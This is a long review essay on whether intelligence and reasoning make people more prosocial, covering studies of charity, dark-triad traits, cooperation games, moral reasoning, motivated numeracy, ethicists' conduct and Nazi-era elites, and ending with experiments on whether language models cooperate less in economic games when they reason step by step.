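In *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?* (2019), Guo, Sun and colleagues gave 518 Chinese undergraduates Raven's test and several questionnaires. Students with higher test scores reported more prosocial behaviour. They also reported more concern for people in trouble, more effort to see things from others' point of view, and a stronger moral identity, meaning that being a moral person mattered more to their sense of who they were. Guo and colleagues found that these qualities could account for the link between intelligence and prosocial behaviour.

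This would be important if it showed that intelligence makes people care more, because concern for people in trouble is close to altruism itself, while seeing another person's point of view could help a swindler as much as a nurse. However, the students described both their feelings and their behaviour, so anyone who wanted to look kind could exaggerate both. The study also doesn't show whether intelligence or concern came first, and parents who talk to their children about other people's feelings might make them both more caring and better at reasoning.

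Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to charitable behavior?*, found no link between IQ and giving or volunteering. They asked 662 people to estimate how much money they had given to charity and how many hours they had volunteered. The correlation with IQ was 0.01 for money and −0.06 for hours, and taking account of income made no real difference. They say they do not know why their results contradict most others.

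The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. The Swedish study mainly measured whether a man had given anything, while Erceg and colleagues asked how much people gave. One person who gives $50,000 can affect a correlation more than hundreds of people who each give $50. People may also misremember how many hours they volunteered. But a sample of 662 people is usually large enough to detect a correlation of 0.19, so the result is a reason to doubt that the Swedish pattern holds everywhere.

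Results from laboratory games also vary. Elinder and Erixson cite four studies in which more intelligent people gave less, three in which they gave more, and two that found no link. One of the three, the study by Guo and colleagues, used questionnaires instead of a game. The results may differ partly because the games differ. Proto and colleagues found that intelligent groups learned to cooperate when they played repeatedly, but in a single anonymous round a selfish player gains nothing by cooperating.

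Personality only weakly predicts behaviour in these games. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, by Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), combines the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. The researchers expected agreeable people to treat others better in every game they examined, and people high in "honesty-humility", who are fair and reluctant to exploit others, to do so whenever a game let them exploit someone. Across more than 50 traits, including selfish ones such as greed, the average correlations with prosocial behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26.

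More intelligent people don't seem to score higher on these traits, which suggests that intelligence doesn't make people kinder by temperament. Elinder and Erixson note that agreeableness and the other main personality traits have little or no correlation with intelligence. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, cites earlier research that found no relationship between honesty-humility and cognitive ability. The more intelligent Swedes may therefore have given more without having kinder personalities, perhaps because they were better informed about whom they could help.

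### The evil genius

The "evil genius" hypothesis in psychology holds that highly intelligent people are more likely to have exploitative personalities, perhaps because they can avoid some of the consequences of treating others badly. The rival "compensatory" hypothesis holds that less intelligent people are more likely to manipulate others because they can't get what they want by more respectable means.

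O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) tested both hypotheses in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*. They combined 48 samples totalling 10,313 people, nearly all from the United States and Canada, to see how intelligence correlates with the three "dark triad" traits: psychopathy, narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people). The average correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, which supports neither hypothesis.

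O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, so their results do not apply to the most severe cases. Michels later analysed 143 studies, most of them on psychopathy, and found correlations from −0.06 to 0.08, according to Clearer Thinking, the website that published the study by Erceg and colleagues. Michels did find a small negative link between intelligence and the part of psychopathy that includes impulsiveness and a history of crime. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) note in *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* that earlier findings on psychopathy were inconsistent, partly because researchers often confused it with other conditions.

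The evidence on Machiavellianism is less settled. O'Boyle and colleagues found a slightly positive correlation with intelligence among students (0.08) and a slightly negative one among other people (−0.04). *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites a more recent meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones that found a link between Machiavellianism and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

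Questionnaires may also miss some of the cleverest manipulators. A man who plans to cheat his business partner has good reason not to admit that he enjoys deceiving people. If intelligent people hide such traits more often, the true correlation could be higher than the measured one. Concealment is less likely to explain the results for psychopathy, because Michels relied where possible on the clinicians' checklist, which does not rely only on what people say about themselves.

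If the meta-analyses are right, intelligence barely predicts whether someone is callous or manipulative, but evil geniuses could still exist. Suppose that 2% of people at every level of intelligence are ruthless. The correlation between intelligence and ruthlessness would be zero, but 1,000 brilliant people would still include about 20 ruthless ones, who might do far more damage than 20 ruthless people of ordinary ability.

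Manipulative people do not seem to be unusually good at reading others, either. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (2025), a meta-analysis of empathy, found that the ability to understand other people's feelings correlated at −0.23 with psychopathy and −0.09 with Machiavellianism. The correlation with narcissism was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Humphrey, Qian and Pollack (2018) found a correlation of −0.29 between Machiavellianism and emotional intelligence, or skill at understanding and managing emotions. Some manipulative people do have this skill, though.

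### One skill used for two ends

In *The Jekyll and Hyde of emotional intelligence* (2011), Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and colleagues studied one part of emotional intelligence, knowing how to regulate emotions so that a situation turns out well. A manager with this skill knows how to calm down before answering an angry email. The researchers wanted to know whether people with this skill behave better, or whether their behavior depends on what they want.

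Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* describes the two studies. In the first, people filled in a questionnaire about their moral identity and then played a game in which each player chose how many points to take from a common pool. More points gave a player a better chance in a lottery, but if everyone took the maximum, there would be no lottery. People with a strong moral identity treated the group better, and this difference was larger among people who were good at regulating emotions.

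The second study measured Machiavellianism, for example by asking whether people agreed that anyone who completely trusts someone else is asking for trouble. Participants also said whether they had done harmful things, such as publicly embarrassing someone at work. More Machiavellian people had treated their colleagues worse, and again the difference was larger among people who were good at regulating emotions.

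According to *Does Emotional Intelligence have a "Dark" Side?*, a review of the literature, skill at managing emotions had no direct relationship with harm to colleagues, but it strengthened the relationship between Machiavellianism and that harm. *Putting 'Emotional Intelligences' in Their Place* similarly suggests that ability improves a person's performance and personality determines whether the performance is kind or harmful. We would expect this pattern if skill helps people do more of what they already want to do.

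However, Côté and colleagues did not experimentally change anyone's skill at regulating emotions, so people who are good at it may differ from others in ways that the researchers did not measure. The second study also relied on people to report their own bad behaviour, and a manipulative person who is good at managing impressions might admit less of it. The findings might also not extend to other abilities, such as logical reasoning.

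If other abilities work the same way, intelligent people could be more prosocial on average even if intelligence never changes what anyone wants. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 80 want to help their neighbours and 20 want to exploit them. A skill that lets each helper do one more good turn a month, and each exploiter one more bad turn, would add 80 good turns and 20 bad ones. Skilled people would then be more helpful on average than unskilled people. If the town had 50 helpers and 50 exploiters, the average difference would be zero, even though the skill would still affect everyone's behaviour.

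The Swedish results therefore fit Hume's view that reason only serves the desires people already have. If most Swedes want to do some good, the more capable ones may do more of it. The results also fit Singer's view that reasoning broadens people's concern. To decide between the two views, researchers would need to find out whether becoming more intelligent changes people's aims, and they cannot learn that from the records of gifts and votes.

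### Does thinking make people selfish?

Researchers can't easily make people more intelligent, but they can make them think for longer. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported ten studies suggesting that people are generous on impulse and become more selfish when they reflect.

Rand and colleagues had groups of four play a public goods game once for real money. They told some players to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. Among players who followed these instructions, those in a hurry contributed about 15 percentage points more of their money. The researchers suggested that people get into the habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, but that, given time, they notice they could keep their money in this game without suffering for it later.

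In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues published the combined results of 21 laboratories that had repeated this experiment. About 66% of the hurried players missed the deadline. The hurried group contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the group that had to wait when the researchers counted every player, but about 10 points more when they counted only players who had followed the instructions.

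Leaving out the players who missed the deadline can create a difference even if hurrying has no effect. Suppose each group contains 30 quick people, who always give 70% of their money, and 60 slow people, who always give 55%. Only the quick people in the hurried group meet the deadline, so that group's measured average is 70%. Everyone in the other group can wait the required 10 seconds, so that group's average is 60%, and the hurried group appears 10 percentage points more generous.

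Counting everyone avoids this problem, because players were assigned to groups at random. But if most players in the hurried group ignored the deadline, they may have thought almost as long as they liked, and the experiment could have missed a real effect of hurrying. The replication is therefore good evidence that telling people to hurry does not make them more generous, but weaker evidence about whether actually hurrying does.

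Later meta-analyses included other ways of discouraging reflection, such as making people remember a string of digits while they decided. Rand (2016) combined 67 studies and found 17.3% more cooperation when researchers encouraged intuition in games where a player could not gain by cooperating. Encouraging intuition made no significant difference in games where the player could gain. This fits his explanation, since a selfish person who thinks carefully still has a reason to cooperate in those games.

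Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) then analysed 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a much smaller effect of intuition. When they left out six experiments in which researchers had encouraged people to rely on emotion instead of reason, they could no longer detect any effect. Those six experiments are hard to interpret, because players told to rely on emotion may guess that the experimenter wants them to be generous.

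The evidence therefore does not show that thinking generally makes people selfish, but thinking may still change what particular people do. A selfish player who gives on impulse may work out that she would earn more by keeping her money, while a generous player who keeps hers may realise how much the others would gain if she gave. If there were similar numbers of each, an experiment that reported only averages would show no effect.

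A few extra seconds in a simple game also allow very little thought. A woman who spent a year reading about famine might decide to give away far more than she would on impulse, or might find better excuses for keeping her money. The studies of moral reasoning are a better guide to which is more likely.

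## Does intelligence improve moral judgement or the defence of what one already wants?

More intelligent people may make better moral judgements (the refinement hypothesis), or they may mainly make a better case for what they already want (the rationalisation hypothesis).

Suppose two farmers share a river. The one upstream wants to take as much water as he likes, and the one downstream wants him to leave more. Both hypotheses predict that clever farmers will argue more skilfully than slow ones. The refinement hypothesis also predicts that clever farmers will agree more often about how to share the water, even when the upstream farmer has to give some up. The rationalisation hypothesis predicts that they will disagree at least as much as slow farmers, because each is better at defending his own claim. It is also possible that intelligence helps a farmer reason about fairness but leaves him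 as biased as before.

### Measuring moral reasoning

In the 1950s, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began asking boys about a man called Heinz, whose wife was dying of cancer. A druggist was charging $2,000 for the only drug that might save her, ten times what it cost him, and Heinz could raise only half. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug, but he cared less about the boys' answers than about their reasons, which he sorted into six stages. He thought people moved through the stages in order, though few reached the last.

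| Stage | What matters to the person | A possible reason for stealing the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | People will blame Heinz if she dies |
| 2 | Getting something in return | He will want her company |
| 3 | Being good in other people's eyes | A good husband would do it |
| 4 | Duty and social order | He promised to look after her |
| 5 | Rights and fair laws | A fair law would not put profit before life |
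| 6 | Universal principles | Anyone's life matters more than property |

A higher stage doesn't guarantee a better motive, though moving up the stages looks like moral improvement because the reasons at the first two are mostly selfish. Someone who steals the drug out of pity for a stranger may be entirely altruistic, yet she scores at stage 3 if the only reason she gives is that a kind person would do it. Carol Gilligan similarly objected that Kohlberg undervalued care for particular people.

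The Defining Issues Test, which James Rest developed in the 1970s, is easier to score. People read several dilemmas, each with a list of 12 considerations, and rank the four they find most important. The first choice gets four points, the second three, the third two and the fourth one. The main score is the percentage of points that go to considerations from the highest stages. If someone ranks such considerations first and third for one dilemma, they get six of the ten points, or 60%.

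Intelligent people tend to do better on this test. Its correlations with measures of intelligence and academic ability mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.5. They may do better partly because the considerations are abstract and hard to read. In 1995, Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow argued that the test largely measures verbal ability. Rest and his colleagues replied that its scores still carried useful information after they had taken verbal ability into account.

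People can also recognise a principled answer without believing it. In 1983, Nicholas Emler and colleagues asked students with moderate and right-wing views to take the test as a left-wing radical would, and their scores rose. The students could already recognise higher-scoring answers but did not choose them when answering for themselves.

Shang and Su (2020), in *Association between moral cognition, moral emotion and prosocial behavior*, examined whether people who reason better about morality also behave better. They combined 39 results covering 9,960 people, from preschool children to adults. Some studies used the Defining Issues Test, while others asked people about dilemmas, such as whether a child on the way to a birthday party should stop to help another child who has fallen over. Moral reasoning correlated with prosocial behaviour at 0.22. Moral emotions, such as guilt, correlated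 with it at 0.27 in 29 results covering 6,946 people, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

This gives the refinement hypothesis some support. If intelligence correlated with moral reasoning at 0.4, and was linked to prosocial behaviour only through moral reasoning, we would expect intelligence and prosocial behaviour to correlate at about 0.4 × 0.22, or 0.09. That is about half the correlation between intelligence and giving among the Swedish conscripts. But Shang and Su note that tests of moral reasoning also involve emotion, and tests of moral emotion involve reasoning. A correlation also doesn't show whether good reasons lead to kind acts or kind people take more interest in moral reasons.

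### Haidt's lawyer

Jonathan Haidt thinks Kohlberg overestimated the role of reasoning in moral judgement. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt argued that people usually judge by quick intuition and then look for reasons to support their judgement, as a lawyer does for a client.

Haidt and his colleagues told students about an adult brother and sister who have sex once. The pair use two forms of contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong and mentioned birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many admitted they couldn't explain their judgement, but they didn't change it.

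The students may have had better reasons than this suggests. In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many people did not believe the encounter would be harmless. A person who can't explain a judgement may also still have good grounds for it, just as a native speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule.

Haidt thinks people often persuade each other by reasoning, but rarely argue themselves out of their own intuitions. Intelligence might not help them do that. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), he cites David Perkins's finding that people with higher IQs could think of more arguments for their own side of a public issue, but not more for the other side. This is what the rationalisation hypothesis predicts. However, Perkins counted arguments, and someone who lists eight for her own side and two for the other may still change her mind if one of the two is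 good enough.

### Skin cream and gun control

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested directly whether skill makes people more biased. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, which is skill at reasoning with numbers, and then a made-up study to interpret. For some participants, the study was about whether banning people from carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of such a problem:

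| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so those cities did better. At a glance, gun control seems to make crime worse, because 223 is much bigger than 75 or 107. Participants had to work out the correct answer without seeing the percentages. Kahan and colleagues switched the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the correct answer. Other participants saw the same kind of table about whether a cream cured a skin rash.

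Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When it was about skin cream, more numerate people did better, and their politics made no difference. When it was about gun control, people did better if the correct answer suited their politics, and this advantage was larger among the more numerate. Among people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly, those whose politics favoured the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to give it than those whose politics favoured the wrong one. Among people who had answered only three correctly, the gap was 25 points.

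Kahan and colleagues think numerate people used their skill selectively. A numerate liberal who at first thought the table showed that bans increase crime would check the figures and find her mistake. If the table seemed to show that bans work, she would accept that without checking.

This bias could even be in a person's interest. One voter's opinion has almost no effect on gun policy, but she may lose friends if she disagrees with them. Kahan and colleagues conclude that each person can gain by believing what her group believes, although everyone loses when voters ignore the evidence. The problem resembles a public goods game in which people put their own interest ahead of the common good by deceiving themselves.

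### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Other researchers have mostly failed to replicate Kahan's main result. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people favoured their own side, but did not find that more numerate people did so more strongly. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people tables about topics such as masks and vaccines, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

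In a statement on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog (2018), Kahan objected that studies with too few participants or a different design cannot show that his result fails to replicate. This is fair, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) addresses much of this objection. The researchers recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was suitable. They used the original numbers and covered gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But being more numerate helped them just as much when the answer didn't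 suit their politics as when it did.

On gun control, the pattern was the reverse of Kahan's. Politics made a difference of about 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 points among the more numerate half, though the contrast was not statistically significant.

Stagnaro and colleagues list one independent team, in Australia, that had replicated Kahan's result, six papers that reported failures to replicate it, and three with mixed results. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* counts one of the mixed results as a failure and describes the science as "hardly settled". The larger and more representative study deserves more weight than a simple count of papers. It suggests that people favour their own side, and that those who are good with numbers make fewer mistakes overall but are about as biased as everyone else.

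This bias may be partly reasonable. It makes sense to check surprising figures more carefully, so someone with good evidence that gun bans work has some reason to look twice at a table that suggests otherwise. But Stagnaro and colleagues found that politics still made a difference of 8 points after they accounted for people's earlier beliefs.

### How ethics professors behave

Ethics professors think about right and wrong for a living, so if reflection improved conduct, we might expect them to behave better than other professors. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust spent several years studying whether they do. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014) summarises their results, some of which appear in the table below. Most come from survey responses by 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The researchers wrote the emails in the table to look as if they came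 from students.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Answered emails that seemed to come from students | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Say they gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it. They also voted no more often and left as many cups behind in conference rooms. Of the philosophy books that were off the shelf in libraries, 8.5% of those on ethics were missing, compared with 5.7% of the others, although nobody knows whether ethicists took them.

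Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 measures and found that ethicists fell short of the relevant standard 20.8% of the time, compared with 21.1% for other philosophers. Ethicists were also no better at living up to their own views. The overall correlation between what people approved of and what they did was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors.

In 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a similar survey of German-speaking professors, 417 of them according to Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019). Ethicists again behaved much like their colleagues on most issues, but they condemned eating meat more strongly and reported eating less of it.

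Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion*, think their findings challenge the view of reasoning and moral conduct that Haidt calls "the rationalist delusion". But ethicists might behave like everyone else for several reasons. Thinking about ethics may have no effect on conduct, or it may improve some people and give others excuses. Schwitzgebel has also suggested that most people aim to be about as good as their peers, so an ethicist who concludes that nearly everyone behaves badly may feel free to do the same.

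Some people may also be drawn to ethics because they find it hard to be good. If studying it then improved them, they might end up no better than chemists who never had that difficulty, and the survey would find no difference. All these professors are also highly educated, so the survey tests the effect of specialising in ethics rather than of being more intelligent.

### Teaching students about meat

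In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether moral argument changes people, using 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an essay by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, and discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute film that included scenes from factory farms. The other half studied charitable giving.

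Peter Singer and Bradford Cokelet expected the lesson on meat to change what students bought, but Schwitzgebel, who had studied what ethicists ate, expected no detectable effect.

The researchers then obtained campus receipts for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals than snacks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others. In a questionnaire about a week later, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

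In another part of the experiment, students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. Only a third used them, and 10% of those in each group chose a meal without meat or fish. So few students took part that this result is weak evidence either way.

The film might have changed the students' behaviour more than the argument did. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) therefore had all the students in three new classes read and discuss the essay, but showed the film in only half of the discussion groups. They compared these students' purchases with those of students not taking the classes.

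| | Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | Purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, discussion and film | 35% before, 51% after | 51% before, 37% after |
| Essay and discussion only | 37% before, 56% after | 50% before, 47% after |
| Not in the classes | – | 52% before, 53% after |

The students changed their opinions about as much without the film as with it. But those who had seen it cut their meat purchases by 15 percentage points, while the others cut theirs by 3, a drop that could easily be chance. The argument may have been enough to change the students' judgement, but they may have needed to see the animals before they bought less meat.

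The evidence for this difference is not strong, because the researchers had receipts for only 113 students in the classes. When they counted all purchases, including snacks, meat purchases fell by 9 points with the film and 5 without it. The 5-point fall was barely statistically significant, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Students who saw the film were also no more likely to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day.

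### Why the students changed and the professors didn't

The professors' results may be consistent with the students', although they seem to conflict. The survey compared what about 185 ethicists and similar numbers of other professors had eaten at a single meal. Given its margin of error, ethicists could have been anywhere from 18 percentage points less likely to eat meat than professors outside philosophy to 2 points more likely. A survey of that size could easily miss a 7-point change like the one in the students' receipts.

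The comparisons also differ. The groups of students in the first study bought similar amounts of meat before the lesson, and only one group then studied the argument against eating it. The other philosophers in the survey may already have known that argument well, since 45% of them thought eating meat was bad. If the argument had influenced both groups of philosophers, comparing them would not show its effect.

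The effect of a lesson may also fade. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Bustamante, who taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The share of these students' meal purchases that contained meat fell from about 58% to about 54%, but was nearly back to its old level by the end of the academic year. The receipts at Riverside covered only weeks, while most of the professors had probably first encountered the arguments years before.

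The students may have responded to more than the argument. In the first study, every teacher who led a discussion about meat was a vegetarian, and some told their students so. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he thought rational argument had probably contributed least, while Cokelet and Singer thought it might have mattered more. The second study supports Schwitzgebel's view of the effect on students' conduct, but supports his co-authors' view of the effect on their opinions.

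In both studies, the researchers deliberately chose a topic on which most philosophers who write about it agree, so eating less meat would count as an improvement by those philosophers' standards. If the students had studied abortion instead, some might have moved one way and some the other, and an average would have hidden both changes. The researchers did not test whether more intelligent students changed more, so their results show that teaching can affect conduct but not that intelligence does.

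### Did reason widen moral concern?

The effects of one lesson are small, but arguments that circulate for centuries might have larger ones. Singer thinks reasoning has gradually led people to extend their concern from their own families and tribes to all humanity and to animals. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over the centuries, and he credits reason along with governments, trade, the growing influence of women, and wider contact with other people's lives.

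Pinker connects some of this progress with rising intelligence. During the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade, with large gains on abstract problems. He suggests that people who get used to thinking abstractly find it easier to imagine changing places with someone else.

The timing makes this hard to test. Test scores were already rising in the first half of the century, when two world wars killed tens of millions of people. Schooling, wealth and health improved over much the same period, and any of them might have made people both better at tests and less cruel.

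The end of slavery in the British Empire shows how hard it is to separate reason from other causes. Campaigners asked how people who valued their own liberty could deny it to others. But in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery largely because it had become less profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still valuable when Parliament banned it in 1807. If Drescher is right, economic interest does not explain the ban.

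Interests still influenced how slavery ended. A major revolt in Jamaica in 1831 showed how costly it would be to keep people enslaved. When Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, it paid £20 million to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Feeling mattered too. In 1788, campaigners published a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with hundreds of people packed below its decks. The diagram may have done for their arguments what the film did for Rachels's essay.

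Intelligent people also argued for slavery. John C. Calhoun, a Yale graduate and one of the ablest debaters in the United States Senate, defended it in 1837 as "a positive good". Histories of moral progress can easily leave out such men, because later generations prefer to remember the arguments that won. If we looked only at Calhoun's opponents, we would overestimate how often intelligent people reasoned their way to the right answer.

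We also judge the past by our own values, so even if moral opinion drifted at random, people in each century would tend to think their ancestors had been slowly approaching the truth. Abolition was plainly progress, but the fact that earlier people disagreed with us is not enough to show that reason caused the change.

### Scientists under the Nazis

Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis concerns a much shorter period. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jews who had lost their posts under a law of April 1933, so a better test is what scientists did when the regime would have accepted them.

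Four brilliant physicists responded differently to the Nazis. Erwin Schrödinger, who was not Jewish, left Berlin in 1933 because he disliked them. Max von Laue stayed and defended Einstein's work. Werner Heisenberg never joined the party, but he stayed and worked on Germany's nuclear programme. Dung calls him perhaps the most striking exception to Aaronson's rule. Pascual Jordan, who had helped Heisenberg develop quantum mechanics, joined the party in 1933.

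Famous scientists also found it easier to leave, because foreign universities wanted them. A village schoolteacher who hated Hitler just as much might have stayed because he had nowhere to go. Departures therefore can't be counted simply as moral judgements, because they also depended on who had job offers abroad.

Educated people in general did not reject the Nazis. Michael Kater found in *Doctors under Hitler* (1989) that about 45% of German physicians joined the party, a much larger share than in the general population. Many had selfish reasons, since membership could help a career and the removal of Jewish doctors created vacancies. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that ethicists were no less likely than other professors to join the party in the 1930s.

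Some of the Nazi regime's worst crimes needed educated organisers. On 20 January 1942, fifteen officials met at a villa on Berlin's Lake Wannsee to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them held doctorates, mostly in law. One, Wilhelm Stuckart, had already co-written a legal commentary on the race laws that took away Jews' citizenship. Mark Roseman describes the officials in *The Villa, the Lake, the Meeting* (2002).

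The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an IQ test to 21 of the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg and published the scores in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). They ranged from 106, for the propagandist Julius Streicher, to 143, for the former economics minister Hjalmar Schacht. The average was 128, well above the general average of 100. Hermann Göring scored 138. The court acquitted Schacht and two others, but most of those it convicted also scored well above average.

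These scores show that high intelligence did not stop men from taking part in terrible crimes, but not that it made them more likely to. Suppose that 10% of people at every level of intelligence support a dictator. If he chooses his ministers from the cleverest of his supporters, they will all be clever, even though intelligence has no effect on who supports him. The doctorates at Wannsee have a similar explanation, because senior German officials had often studied law. To find out whether intelligence made Germans more or less likely to support the Nazis, we would need to compare clever and less clever Germans who faced similar risks and rewards.

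The men at Wannsee seem to have understood how others would see their plans. Adolf Eichmann prepared the minutes, which use the phrase "evacuation to the East". He testified at his trial in 1961 that the men had talked openly about killing, and that he had put it into official language afterwards.

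## Do language models cooperate more as their reasoning improves?

Researchers can separate the effects of reasoning from those of other traits more easily in a language model than in a person. Some models can either answer at once or first write out intermediate steps, so the same model can play the same game with and without the extra reasoning. Researchers can also compare models that reason about equally well but come from companies that trained them differently. If intelligence by itself made agents altruistic, we would expect extra reasoning to make a model more generous, and equally able models to be about equally generous.

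### Adding reasoning to a model

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, first tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally answers directly. It played a single four-player public goods game with the usual doubled pot, and could contribute either all of its 100 points or none.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When Li and Shirado made it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, it contributed about 60% less often, and with 15 steps it contributed in only 33% of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and then answer again had a similar effect.

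The extra steps may have given GPT-4o a selfish goal as well as improving its reasoning. It wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step included ensuring its own self-interest, though the instructions hadn't told it to pursue only its own points. This could happen if a model asked to analyse a game treats winning as the player's aim.

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. The first two columns of figures show how often each model cooperated in 100 trials. The last column shows how many of its 100 points each model gave, on average, to a partner who had none.

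| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 50 → 42 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek: V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | 41 → 32 |

The reasoning models gave less in every comparison, but the size of the drop varied widely. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet comparison is the most informative, because it used the same model with extended thinking on and off. OpenAI trained o1 separately from GPT-4o, so those two models may differ in more than reasoning. With extended thinking on, Claude still contributed in 93 of 100 public goods games, which suggests that a model can reason at length without becoming a free rider. DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated even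 without reasoning.

The o1 model also paid less often than GPT-4o to fine a player who had taken points from someone else (59 of 100 trials, compared with 98), so it did less for others in both ways. DeepSeek-R1, however, fined such players slightly more often than V3 did.

Li and Shirado borrowed their title from Rand's study of hurried players. Other laboratories repeated that study and did not reproduce its main result. Li and Shirado suggest that models act greedily when they reason because the reasoning techniques come partly from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Their suggestion is speculative, and it does not explain why extended thinking made so little difference to Claude.

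### Groups of models

Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play for ten rounds. They did not tell the models how many rounds there would be, only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o contributed at a very high rate throughout, while groups of o1 contributed only about 20% of the time.

The GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and the o1 groups 740. These totals seem to count only what a group gained by contributing. A player who contributes gives up 100 points and the group receives 200, so 40 contributions, one from each player in each round, would gain the group 4,000 points. If we also count the 100 points that each player received in every round, the GPT-4o groups ended with about two-thirds more than the o1 groups.

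In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its points while GPT-4o contributed. When two of each played together, the models also influenced each other. About 58% of them contributed at first, but this fell below 50% as GPT-4o contributed less often and o1 somewhat more often. All four players would have earned more if o1 had contributed as often as GPT-4o did at first.

The more intelligent students at Warwick learned to cooperate when they played repeatedly, but the o1 groups did not. This was not especially clever even as selfish play. A selfish player who thinks each round may be the last has little reason to contribute, but after several rounds with the same partners, o1 had some evidence that the game would continue.

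The kind of reasoning may matter more than the amount. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds each model could see. They told the models to aim for long-term rewards and said there was a high chance, such as 99%, of another round.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, models cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds, but only 21% when it could see 80. Liu and colleagues think that an old defection stays in view and keeps provoking retaliation. Models were often more forgiving when they did not reason step by step.

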